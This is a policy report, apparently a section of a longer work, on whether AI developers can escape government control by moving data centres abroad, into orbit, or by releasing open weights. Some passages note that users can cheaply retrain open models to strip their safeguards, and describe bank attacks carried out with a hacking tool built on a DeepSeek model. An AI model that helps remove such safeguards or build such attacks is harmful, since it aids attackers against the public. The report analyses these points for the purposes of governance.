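The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with an American parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. This fits commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's statement to Congress in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran the data centres. But WilmerHale points out that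 American operators are not exempt from the first part of the rule, so Microsoft would still need permission to rent a large cluster to ByteDance.

The rule allows some renting. The department will decide applications case by case, and the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that choose which video a user sees next. It also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country haven't been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese developer needs a licence to rent the same chips in Johor but not in Virginia.

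The department also claims that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Holland & Knight explain that it now considers a chip to be "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power, and that it advises anyone who broke this requirement to report themselves. This will surprise operators who relied on its earlier advice that renting out computing power wasn't an export. The department had urged Congress to pass the remote-access bill that was pending when it issued the June order to Anthropic. The House passed the bill, but it hasn't become law, so a court may yet decide that the department has exceeded its authority. An operator that sued would still need the department to approve its next licence.

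### Why American rules reach Malaysia

A company can choose among dozens of tax havens, but it has very few places to buy the chips it needs to train a large model. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. All three rely on American software, equipment or components.

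The US government uses this dependence through its foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made entirely abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology, software or equipment. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the goods need not contain an American part or pass through the United States. A B200 that TSMC made in Taiwan therefore remains subject to American law when a Malaysian company installs it in Johor and rents it out.

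Large companies generally take such claims seriously because they have business in the United States to lose. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for supplying foreign-made sensors and car software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Four months earlier Applied Materials, an American maker of chip equipment, had agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines to a blacklisted Chinese company through its Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. But the machines were shipped in 2021 and 2022, so the Chinese company had years to use them before the settlement.

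A data-centre operator has similar reasons to obey. Nvidia introduces faster chips almost every year, and an operator that can't buy them will struggle to keep its customers. The department can also put pressure on governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the department may impose import restrictions on a country that tolerates evasion. Malaysia's trade minister announced that month that data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use.

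### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly the American government may use these powers. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, was spun off from a Chinese gaming business. It bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. American authorities suspect that it also sent chips to China, which would be smuggling rather than renting. Megaspeed denies this, and prosecutors have not charged it.

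The investigation began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The department didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

The department listed six other companies at the same time, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and denied that the unit had ever diverted restricted chips. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the filing refers only to a "significant risk" that the seven companies would help divert chips.

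Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the listing would do little because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and the listing lacked a footnote that usually extends such bans to foreign-made goods. A spokesman for the department replied that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with the department, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips worldwide. Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months earlier. The listing may do more to limit Megaspeed's business in Malaysia, where the government said it would tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

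It isn't clear why the Commerce Department waited so long. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that his department had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, and he blamed Commerce. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry. Nvidia lobbied against the rule on remote access, but there is no public proof that it delayed action on Megaspeed.

Relations with China may also explain the delay. The department added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and it held off listing DeepSeek. In September 2025 it had extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a listed company, then suspended this change for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The government may have delayed because of that truce or because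 Nvidia lobbied it, but neither explanation would mean that it lacked the power to act.

### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Even a determined government would find the new rule hard to enforce. The department has only about a dozen officers abroad to check where American goods end up, and it relies largely on sellers and data centres to check their customers. An officer can count the chips in a building, but needs the operator's records to find out who is using them and for whom. If the operator lies, the government may not find out for years.

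Several people have accused Chinese developers of using chips they weren't allowed to use. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that Moonshot, DeepSeek and two other companies had built their latest models on Blackwell chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported that smugglers had taken apart thousands of chips abroad and brought them into China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that it seemed "far-fetched". None of the accusers has published enough evidence to settle the matter.

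In the long run, Chinese chips may threaten American control more than smuggling does. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next-generation AI chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. Doing the same training on Chinese chips generally takes more chips, time and engineering, but cheap electricity and state subsidies make this affordable. Many other Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia, partly because they have built their work around its CUDA software.

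Jensen Huang argues that export controls speed up this change by giving Chinese companies a reason to switch. He may be right, although he has a financial interest because his company sells chips. China can't reach the same standard just by buying equipment, because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell it an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine. If Chinese manufacturers catch up anyway, Washington will lose much of its influence over Chinese developers, and Beijing will gain some because those developers will depend on chips from companies it can control.

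### American companies in the Gulf

American developers can buy the best chips at home, so they have other reasons to train abroad. The largest project is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI announced in May 2025. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to run it. The planned cluster would use 1 gigawatt of power, on a campus that may eventually use 5. A recent Nvidia chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 1 gigawatt could run roughly 500,000 chips. The first 200 megawatts were due to open in 2026.

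The project needed American permission from the beginning. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That many chips would use only about 70 megawatts. In July 2026 the department let the Emirati government and certain approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Companies without that approval still need a licence, though the department presumes it will grant one. As reasons for the change, the department cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion of the chips. The Emirates also reaffirmed a promise to match their spending on the project with investment in American AI infrastructure.

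Stargate UAE depends on the American government for its chips, so OpenAI could hardly have built it to escape that government. The Emirates offered cheap energy, land and a lot of money. Their state-backed investors also own shares in American AI companies.

Still, the arrangement gives another government some power over American AI. Once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, Emirati officials control the site and its electricity supply. Washington can refuse to send more chips, but it can't easily retrieve half a million already there. A future American president who wanted to restrict training would have to persuade the Emirates to cooperate, or threaten something they valued more than the data centre.

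### Power, land and neighbours

Limits on data centres push construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and resumed in 2022 with strict conditions. Data-centre developers built across the strait in Johor, which had plenty of land and power. Singapore's policy had nothing to do with AI models, but it is part of the reason Malaysia has some of the data centres that Chinese companies rent today.

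American towns and counties have begun to impose limits too. Residents complain about noise, water use and electricity bills. According to Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, such opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between late March and June 2025. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, ended automatic approval for new ones that year. Even Texas, which has worked hard to attract the industry, passed a law in 2025 that lets grid operators cut off large new users in an emergency.

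Companies have responded to local opposition in different ways. In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. When the city council of Tucson, Arizona, rejected a large project in August 2025, the developers kept their site outside the city and redesigned the cooling system to use much less water. Elon Musk's company xAI faced opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, over the gas turbines that powered its data centre there. It put more turbines a short distance away in Mississippi, where state regulators let it run them temporarily without an air permit.

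The xAI case comes closest to a company crossing a border for a more lenient rule, but that rule was about air pollution. The other companies were looking for places with enough land and electricity and fewer objections from neighbours. Many of the sites were still only planned, so companies could move them without spending much. A county that bans data centres will therefore usually keep them out, but it is unlikely to reduce the total number much while other counties want the tax revenue.

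None of these companies moved to avoid a rule on how developers may train or test a model. This is weak evidence that developers won't move to avoid such rules, since few governments have imposed one strict enough to be worth avoiding. Whether moving would help a developer also depends on how legislators write the rule. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These duties apply to the company wherever it trains, so OpenAI can't escape them by using data centres in Texas or Abu Dhabi. If California instead required a safety permit for each large training run inside the state, a developer could avoid needing one by renting computers in Nevada.

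## Can computing be put where no state's rules apply?

A developer that rents computers in Nevada to avoid a California permit still has to obey Nevada and federal law. Some technologists have hoped to escape government control by putting computers where no government is in charge. They have tried a platform at sea, persuaded a government to create a zone with its own rules, and now plan to use orbit. Wherever the computers go, it matters who licenses them, supplies them and can cut them off.

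### A data centre on a gun platform

In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs put servers on a Second World War anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. A British court strengthened his claim in 1968 when it acquitted him of firearms charges because the platform stood outside British waters. The entrepreneurs' company, HavenCo, offered to store data there, beyond the reach of any other country's courts.

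HavenCo's founders thought revenue might reach $65 million by the end of the third year. They got about ten customers, mostly gambling sites, according to the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2012) in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*. The company that provided their cable link went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, and the satellite link they used instead was about as fast as a good home connection. One founder, Ryan Lackey, estimated that hosting on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land.

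HavenCo also had little legal protection to sell. If a company stored its emails on Sealand to keep them from an American court, the court could still order the company to fetch them and jail its managers if they refused. To escape the court, the company would have had to move its offices, managers and bank accounts too, and the platform measured only 120 feet by 50. Gambling companies had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and then they usually rented servers there as well.

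HavenCo also had no protection against Sealand itself. In 2002 the Bates family turned away a film-streaming business because they feared that the United States would complain to Britain. Lackey agreed to step back from the company. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, kept his computers and in effect nationalised HavenCo. Bates's son Michael disputes this. Lackey could have sued in another country, but the court would probably have ruled that Sealand wasn't a sovereign state, which would have destroyed the company's selling point. Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed "not from too much law but from too little". Its website went offline in 2008.

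HavenCo was small and disorganised, so a better-run company might succeed where it failed. Its failure also doesn't show what a hostile government would do, because no government tried to close it. Britain could have claimed authority over the platform because it had extended its territorial waters from 3 to 12 miles in 1987. But an AI developer on a platform would have the same trouble with customers. If it sold to Americans through American banks, American courts could reach it.

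Putting computing on a ship wouldn't place it beyond every state's rules. In October 2023 an art project called Del Complex announced a fleet of barges, each carrying 10,000 Nvidia chips, that would train AI models in international waters. A real barge on the high seas would be subject to the law of the country that registered it, and any navy may board a ship that has no nationality. The barge's owners would also need a port willing to supply fuel and spare parts.

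### Próspera

Honduras tried to offer investors light rules within an existing state. A 2013 law let private organisers run special zones, called ZEDEs after their Spanish initials, with their own taxes, courts and business regulations. Honduran criminal law still applied. An American company, Honduras Próspera, set up the best-known zone, Próspera, on the island of Roatán. Businesses there can follow another country's regulations for their industry or propose their own. Próspera's investors include a fund backed by Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel.

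Many Hondurans saw the zones as a loss of sovereignty, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law. That December, Honduras Próspera brought a claim for nearly $11 billion, about two-thirds of the government's annual budget, under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It argued that Honduras had promised the zone 50 years of legal stability. In September 2024 the Honduran Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start.

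The claim went to arbitrators at the World Bank's investment-dispute centre. Honduras withdrew from the centre's convention in 2024, but withdrawal doesn't end cases already under way. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected Honduras's argument that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. They had not ruled on the claim itself when Nasry Asfura, whose party had created the zones, became president in January 2026. Próspera had stayed open throughout the dispute.

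The case gives some support to the view that capital can escape politics, because a company protected by a treaty can make it extremely expensive for a small country to reverse a policy. But the treaty works only because governments signed it and their courts will enforce an award. Arbitrators usually award money, so even if Honduras Próspera wins completely, it might receive compensation but lose the zone.

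Próspera has attracted mainly medical and cryptocurrency businesses, not frontier AI companies. A large data centre would need far more power than Roatán's grid can supply. It would also need American chips, whose export the US Commerce Department could block with a letter to the supplier.

### Freedom cities

Some of Próspera's supporters want similar zones in the United States. In March 2023, Donald Trump proposed building up to ten new "freedom cities" on federal land. A lobby group with ties to Próspera, the Freedom Cities Coalition, later drafted legislation that would let such cities opt out of some federal regulations. Its supporters hoped for faster approval of drug trials, nuclear reactors and construction. Congress had not passed a freedom-cities law by the end of 2025.

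Promoters wanted to create a zone for AI and robotics, called Frontier Valley, at a former naval air base in Alameda, across the bay from San Francisco, but it was only a plan. The Department of Energy came closest to a working version in July 2025, when it chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory, for AI data centres and power plants. Companies that build there can avoid some local obstacles, but they lease the land from the federal government.

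A freedom city would have a similar weakness. Its residents would depend on an exemption that a later Congress could repeal, and they would still be on American soil. Unless the exemption covered export controls, the June 2026 order to Anthropic would have applied there as it did in San Francisco.

### One million satellites

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. About 17,000 satellites of all kinds operate today. The FCC licenses satellites and their use of radio. It approved the project, called Starmind, on 25 November, over objections from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites" (2026).

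TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* explains that the approval covers only backup radio links and emergency control, because the satellites will communicate mainly by laser. SpaceX must submit more documents before it uses some of the orbits above 600 kilometres. It must operate one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and all of them by 2040, or it could lose the authorization. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that SpaceX said in its share-sale documents that it might begin as early as 2028.

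The FCC has accepted three other applications, for about 88,000, 51,600 and 100,000 satellites, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin was still waiting for approval when SpaceX got its own, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026).

Each Starmind satellite would be at least 70 metres across and generate up to 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. That is enough to power roughly 125 of Nvidia's recent chips, at about 2 kilowatts each. Matching the 1-gigawatt cluster planned in Abu Dhabi would take 4,000 satellites. Training a large model would mean linking thousands of satellites closely enough to work as one computer, so the first ones would probably be more useful for running models that are already trained.

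### Whose law applies in orbit?

No country can own any part of space, but under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states' laws can still apply there. Article VI makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, including those of private companies. It also requires the appropriate state to authorize a company's activities and provide "continuing supervision." Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. An American court can therefore apply American law to a computer on an American-registered satellite, even while the satellite passes over China.

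A company can't register its satellites in any country it likes, because under a later convention only a "launching state" may register one. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or launch site. If SpaceX launches a satellite from Texas, the United States is a launching state, whoever owns the satellite.

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to license four satellites for Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because they were so small that other operators might not be able to track them. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. The FCC could not bring them down, but Swarm needed its permission for later satellites and agreed to pay a $900,000 penalty.

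Governments also have power over the links to customers. SpaceX plans to connect Starmind through Starlink, its satellite internet service, which needs permission to operate in each country it serves. In 2024 a Brazilian judge froze Starlink's bank accounts in a dispute over fines owed by X, Musk's social network. Starlink at first refused to block X in Brazil, but agreed within days.

### What satellites avoid

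Orbit does free a developer from some rules on the ground.

| What a data centre needs | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| A site | Zoning approval, and sometimes a local vote | No local approval, except for the launch site |
| Electricity | A grid connection, often after years of waiting | Its own solar panels |
| Permission to start | State and local permits | A launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration and a satellite licence from the FCC |
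| Links to customers | Cables | Lasers and radio, with ground equipment that each country can license |
| Chips | A few suppliers subject to American controls | The same suppliers |

Local opposition to data centres is growing. American voters approved dozens of measures to restrict them in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to CBS News. Putting data centres in orbit would let companies avoid these local votes, because counties have no say over satellites. The companies would still be subject to the federal government, which approved the plan and would gain influence at the counties' expense.

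Data laws would also still apply to the company. The Mondaq briefing notes that European privacy law applies to companies wherever they process data, and that the US CLOUD Act would reach data on a satellite just as it reaches emails stored in Europe.

The American government's strongest hold on SpaceX is on Earth, where the company has its headquarters, factories and launch sites. Satellites also wear out, and if they last about five years, as Starlink's do, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year to keep a million in orbit. The government could stop those launches, but it might hesitate because it relies on SpaceX to launch its astronauts and many of its military satellites.

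### Is orbit worth the cost?

In its application, SpaceX predicted that space would offer the cheapest AI computing "within a few years", Scientific American reports. But it warned investors in its share-sale filing that the technology was "unproven" and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Ziady's *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*.

Outside estimates from before the approval support the warning. Andrew McCalip, an engineer who built a public calculator to compare data centres in orbit and on the ground, estimated in early 2026 that a 1-gigawatt data centre would cost about $42 billion in orbit, almost three times as much as on the ground, excluding chips in both cases. Google researchers estimated in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before launching a data centre cost about as much as powering one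 on the ground. They thought prices could fall that far by the mid-2030s. Google has its own plans for orbital computing, so it isn't neutral, but even its estimate implies a large fall from the current price of over $3,000 a kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

Free sunlight would save an orbital data centre relatively little money. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt data centre running all year would spend about $530 million on electricity, or $2.6 billion over five years. McCalip estimates that going to orbit would add more than $25 billion. Satellites also need large radiators, because no air carries heat away in a vacuum, and nobody can easily replace a failed chip.

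Time may matter more than electricity prices. A developer facing a five-year wait for a grid connection while its competitors pulled ahead might pay a great deal to start sooner. But satellites aren't ready either, and a developer that can't build in one county can usually move to another for much less than $25 billion.

### Gaps in the law

Some lawyers think governments are unprepared for orbital data centres even if they have the power to regulate them. No single American agency is in charge. The FCC, for example, reviews radio use and debris, while the Federal Aviation Administration reviews launches. In 2026 the Office of Space Commerce started a voluntary pilot scheme to certify new kinds of space activity, but a certificate has "no direct legal effect", according to Mondaq. A company could satisfy every agency without any of them examining which models it trains or runs.

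Audits would be difficult because nobody could examine the computers in person after launch. Inspectors would have to rely on the operator's records and data, and the treaty doesn't specify how much checking counts as "continuing supervision". But a hidden data centre is less likely in orbit than in a warehouse, because inspectors could count the chips before launch and other countries can track the satellites.

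American export controls may also have a gap. Under US rules, launching something into space doesn't count as exporting it, so the November 2026 rule on remote access may not stop a Chinese company from renting chips on an American satellite, just as it doesn't stop one from renting them in Virginia. The Commerce Department could presumably close this gap with another rule.

Liability is a harder problem. If a satellite falls on a house, the launching state must pay for the damage, but the space treaties give no remedy to someone harmed by a model that runs on the satellite. That person would have to sue the company under ordinary national law, possibly in a foreign court.

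Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which companies choose where to register their satellites and so which law governs other people's data. Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026) lists his proposed remedies, including a compensation fund that covers more than physical damage and a rule that satellites must have a "genuine link" to the country that registers them.

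The shipping industry gives reason to take his warning seriously and to doubt that remedy. International law has required a genuine link between ships and their flags since the 1950s, yet shipowners worldwide still register in Panama and Liberia, which impose few requirements. Satellite companies have less choice for now, because only a few countries can launch large satellites. If many more countries built launch sites and competed for customers, companies could choose a lenient one, although they would still need chips and permission to serve customers on the ground.

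## Does publishing or distributing a model put it beyond control?

If a company moves its headquarters or computers abroad, the new host country can still order it to stop. The developer of an open-weight model, however, releases the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run or change the model. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor its government can get the copies back. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by retraining it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current governance is not equipped to handle this risk.

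Release also lets one country decide for all the others. The United States could forbid American developers from publishing their weights, but if China lets its developers publish theirs, Americans will still be affected by the Chinese models.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer that a White House adviser accused of using restricted chips in Thailand, launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the model's weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model of that size. In the company's own tests, K3 came behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but ahead of the other models tested.

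The published K3 package is 1.56 terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model takes much more equipment, because the chips have to hold all of it in fast memory. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts" (sub-networks) at a time, which reduces the computation needed but not the memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI chips.

That recommendation is for serving many people efficiently, and the minimum is much lower. AMD, which wants to sell chips for running K3, calculates that the model fits on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide for users of a popular program for running models, lists a set-up of two linked servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Servers like these probably cost several hundred thousand dollars. Few hobbyists could afford that, but a medium-sized company could, and anyone who passes a cloud provider's checks can rent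 them.

The licence lets people copy, modify and run K3 for their own purposes without paying. A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Kevin Xu and Graham Webster, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, point out that almost every cloud company that resells models takes in more than that.

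Moonshot needs those companies. It stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*.

### What Washington has done

The Trump administration accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Moonshot denied it, and several AI researchers doubted that the accusation was technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The White House reportedly considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List. More than 20 companies wrote to oppose restrictions, including Microsoft and Nvidia, which both sell products that people use to run open models. A coalition of 200 smaller technology companies argued that limits "wouldn't stop their proliferation", in a letter quoted in The Week's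 *AI*.

No general ban followed. In October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not blacklisted any developer over distillation and was relying on public procurement bans, American companies' technical defences and competition from American open models. In mid-November a ban was still only being discussed, according to Business Standard. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation, whose recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which Chinese models businesses already use.

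A ban might not survive in court. Peter Harrell, a former Biden official whom Xu and Webster cite, thinks judges might treat a plain download as an exempt transfer of "information". A similar exemption helped TikTok in 2020. *The open weight paradox* explains that the Biden administration's abandoned rule on exporting weights covered only certain closed models and excluded published ones.

Blacklisting Moonshot might not achieve much either. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the Entity List when it released GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks by one measure. The listing may have slowed Zhipu, but it did not stop the company from training the model or others from downloading it.

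### How far behind are open models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When an open model reaches a given score, Epoch measures how long ago a closed model first reached it. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that open models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. An 8-point gap is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months apart.

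The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 open models trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks, and by about seven on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly. Public tests may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compared them with private tests and found that they understated it by almost a factor of two. However, its estimate may overstate the lag, because some outside companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers the models' scores.

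A government that regulates only the leading developers therefore only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. Suppose a law stops them from selling a model that can write working cyberattacks until they have added good safeguards. Six or seven months later, somebody publishes a model with the same ability and safeguards that users can remove. Something like this may already have happened. The House committees cite a September 2026 report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

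Half a year is useful if people can fix the problem in that time. If a software company repairs a flaw within those six months, the flaw is gone for good for customers who install the update. But six months may not be enough to build a defence against a biological weapon that a model could help someone make.

It is also unclear whether the lag would stay the same if a law slowed the leaders down. If open developers progress independently, they would overtake the leaders about four months into a one-year pause. But if they depend on distillation or copying the leaders' methods, they would slow down too. This is one reason the dispute over distillation matters for regulation. Moonshot attributes K3's improvements to changes in the model's design.

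Laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute have another problem. These are some of Epoch's estimates, measured in floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform:

| Model | Release | Open weights? | Index score | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | No | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) |
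| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Yes | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ (likely) |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Yes | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ (likely) |

Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored about the same with perhaps one-eightieth of the training compute. California's frontier AI law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times what K2.5 used. A threshold that covers today's leading models can therefore miss an open model that matches them soon afterwards, even if the law applies to its developer.

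### Training spread over many sites

Many proposals for regulating training assume that it happens in a few enormous data centres. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests risk assessments before the largest training runs and, eventually, inspections of the data centres. He expects a leading run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. But he says his proposals would be much less attractive if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

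Ordinary training is hard to spread across distant sites because the chips must keep their copies of the weights in sync. Each group of chips processes different text, and after every step the groups combine their results into one update. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the update is 144 gigabytes. Sending that over a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection takes about 19 minutes, while the calculation may take seconds. Links inside a data centre are hundreds of times faster.

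Some newer methods combine the results much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps before averaging its changes with the other sites'. Spread over those steps, the same 19 minutes adds only about 2 seconds per step, and compressing the updates reduces the delay further. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 that this could work for small language models. The copies diverge between averages, which can make training less efficient, and every site still needs enough chips to train a whole copy.

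Public runs of this kind are far smaller than frontier training runs. Covenant-72B was the largest as of March 2026, according to its developers. They trained the 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or word fragments. This took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took roughly 1,000 times as many.

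Even if the methods improve, spreading out a training run does not reduce the number of chips it needs. An inspector looking for one 5-gigawatt site could miss 500 ordinary 10-megawatt sites, but the developer would still have to buy tens of millions of chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Distributed training therefore weakens inspections more than it weakens controls on chip sales.

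Governments can also count sites together. The American remote access rule does this even for a cloud service spread over several locations, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Sites in different countries would be harder to count together, because each government would see only its own share and have to rely on the others for the rest.

### What governments can still control

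Nobody can recall K3, but governments can make it harder to sell. Most businesses would rather pay for access than run their own servers, and nearly all the companies that sell access must sign a contract with Moonshot under its licence. Xu and Webster argue that the American government can intervene in these contracts. The Commerce Department can block some transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries, and sanctions could make it illegal for an American cloud company to do any business with Moonshot. In 2025 officials considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

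Companies that run K3 internally don't need a contract. A developer can also adapt the model, rename it and build it into another product. The House committees warn that the buyer may never learn where the model came from. Congress could try to ban downloading and using Chinese models. That would discourage businesses with lawyers and auditors, but probably not criminals.

Governments have more control over the next model than over one already released. Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected release in November, and Moonshot may need more than a year between major releases, instead of about six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) attributes both claims to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters or know the companies. The US curbs probably did not cause Zhipu's delay by themselves, because they had only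 just taken effect and existing data centres had until February to comply. One of the sources thought the curbs could push the release into 2027.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mostly affect smaller updates, while limits on computing would affect the large training runs behind flagship models. He expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. It is uncertain whether Chinese chips can narrow it again. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether systems built on Huawei's chips can handle long training runs.

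Existing copies of K3 will keep working whatever happens to its successors. But they will become less valuable to most businesses as better models appear, so a government that slows the next release still limits what open models can do relative to closed ones.

Publication is also a business decision, and developers can change their minds. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed. The company began publishing weights because that model attracted little attention, and K3's licence already withdraws some of the permissions the company used to grant. The Chinese government encourages open models, but the House committees note reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones. If it did, American users would keep the models they had already downloaded but get no new ones. Open release has put Chinese models largely beyond the US government's control, but their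 developers are still subject to the Chinese government.

### When one copy is enough

Restrictions on hosting and sales do little to stop someone who needs only one copy. The House committees say a person can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This suggests that an attacker can do serious damage without millions of customers or a frontier data centre. However, it doesn't show that the attacks would have failed without the tool, and the committees were making a case against Chinese models.

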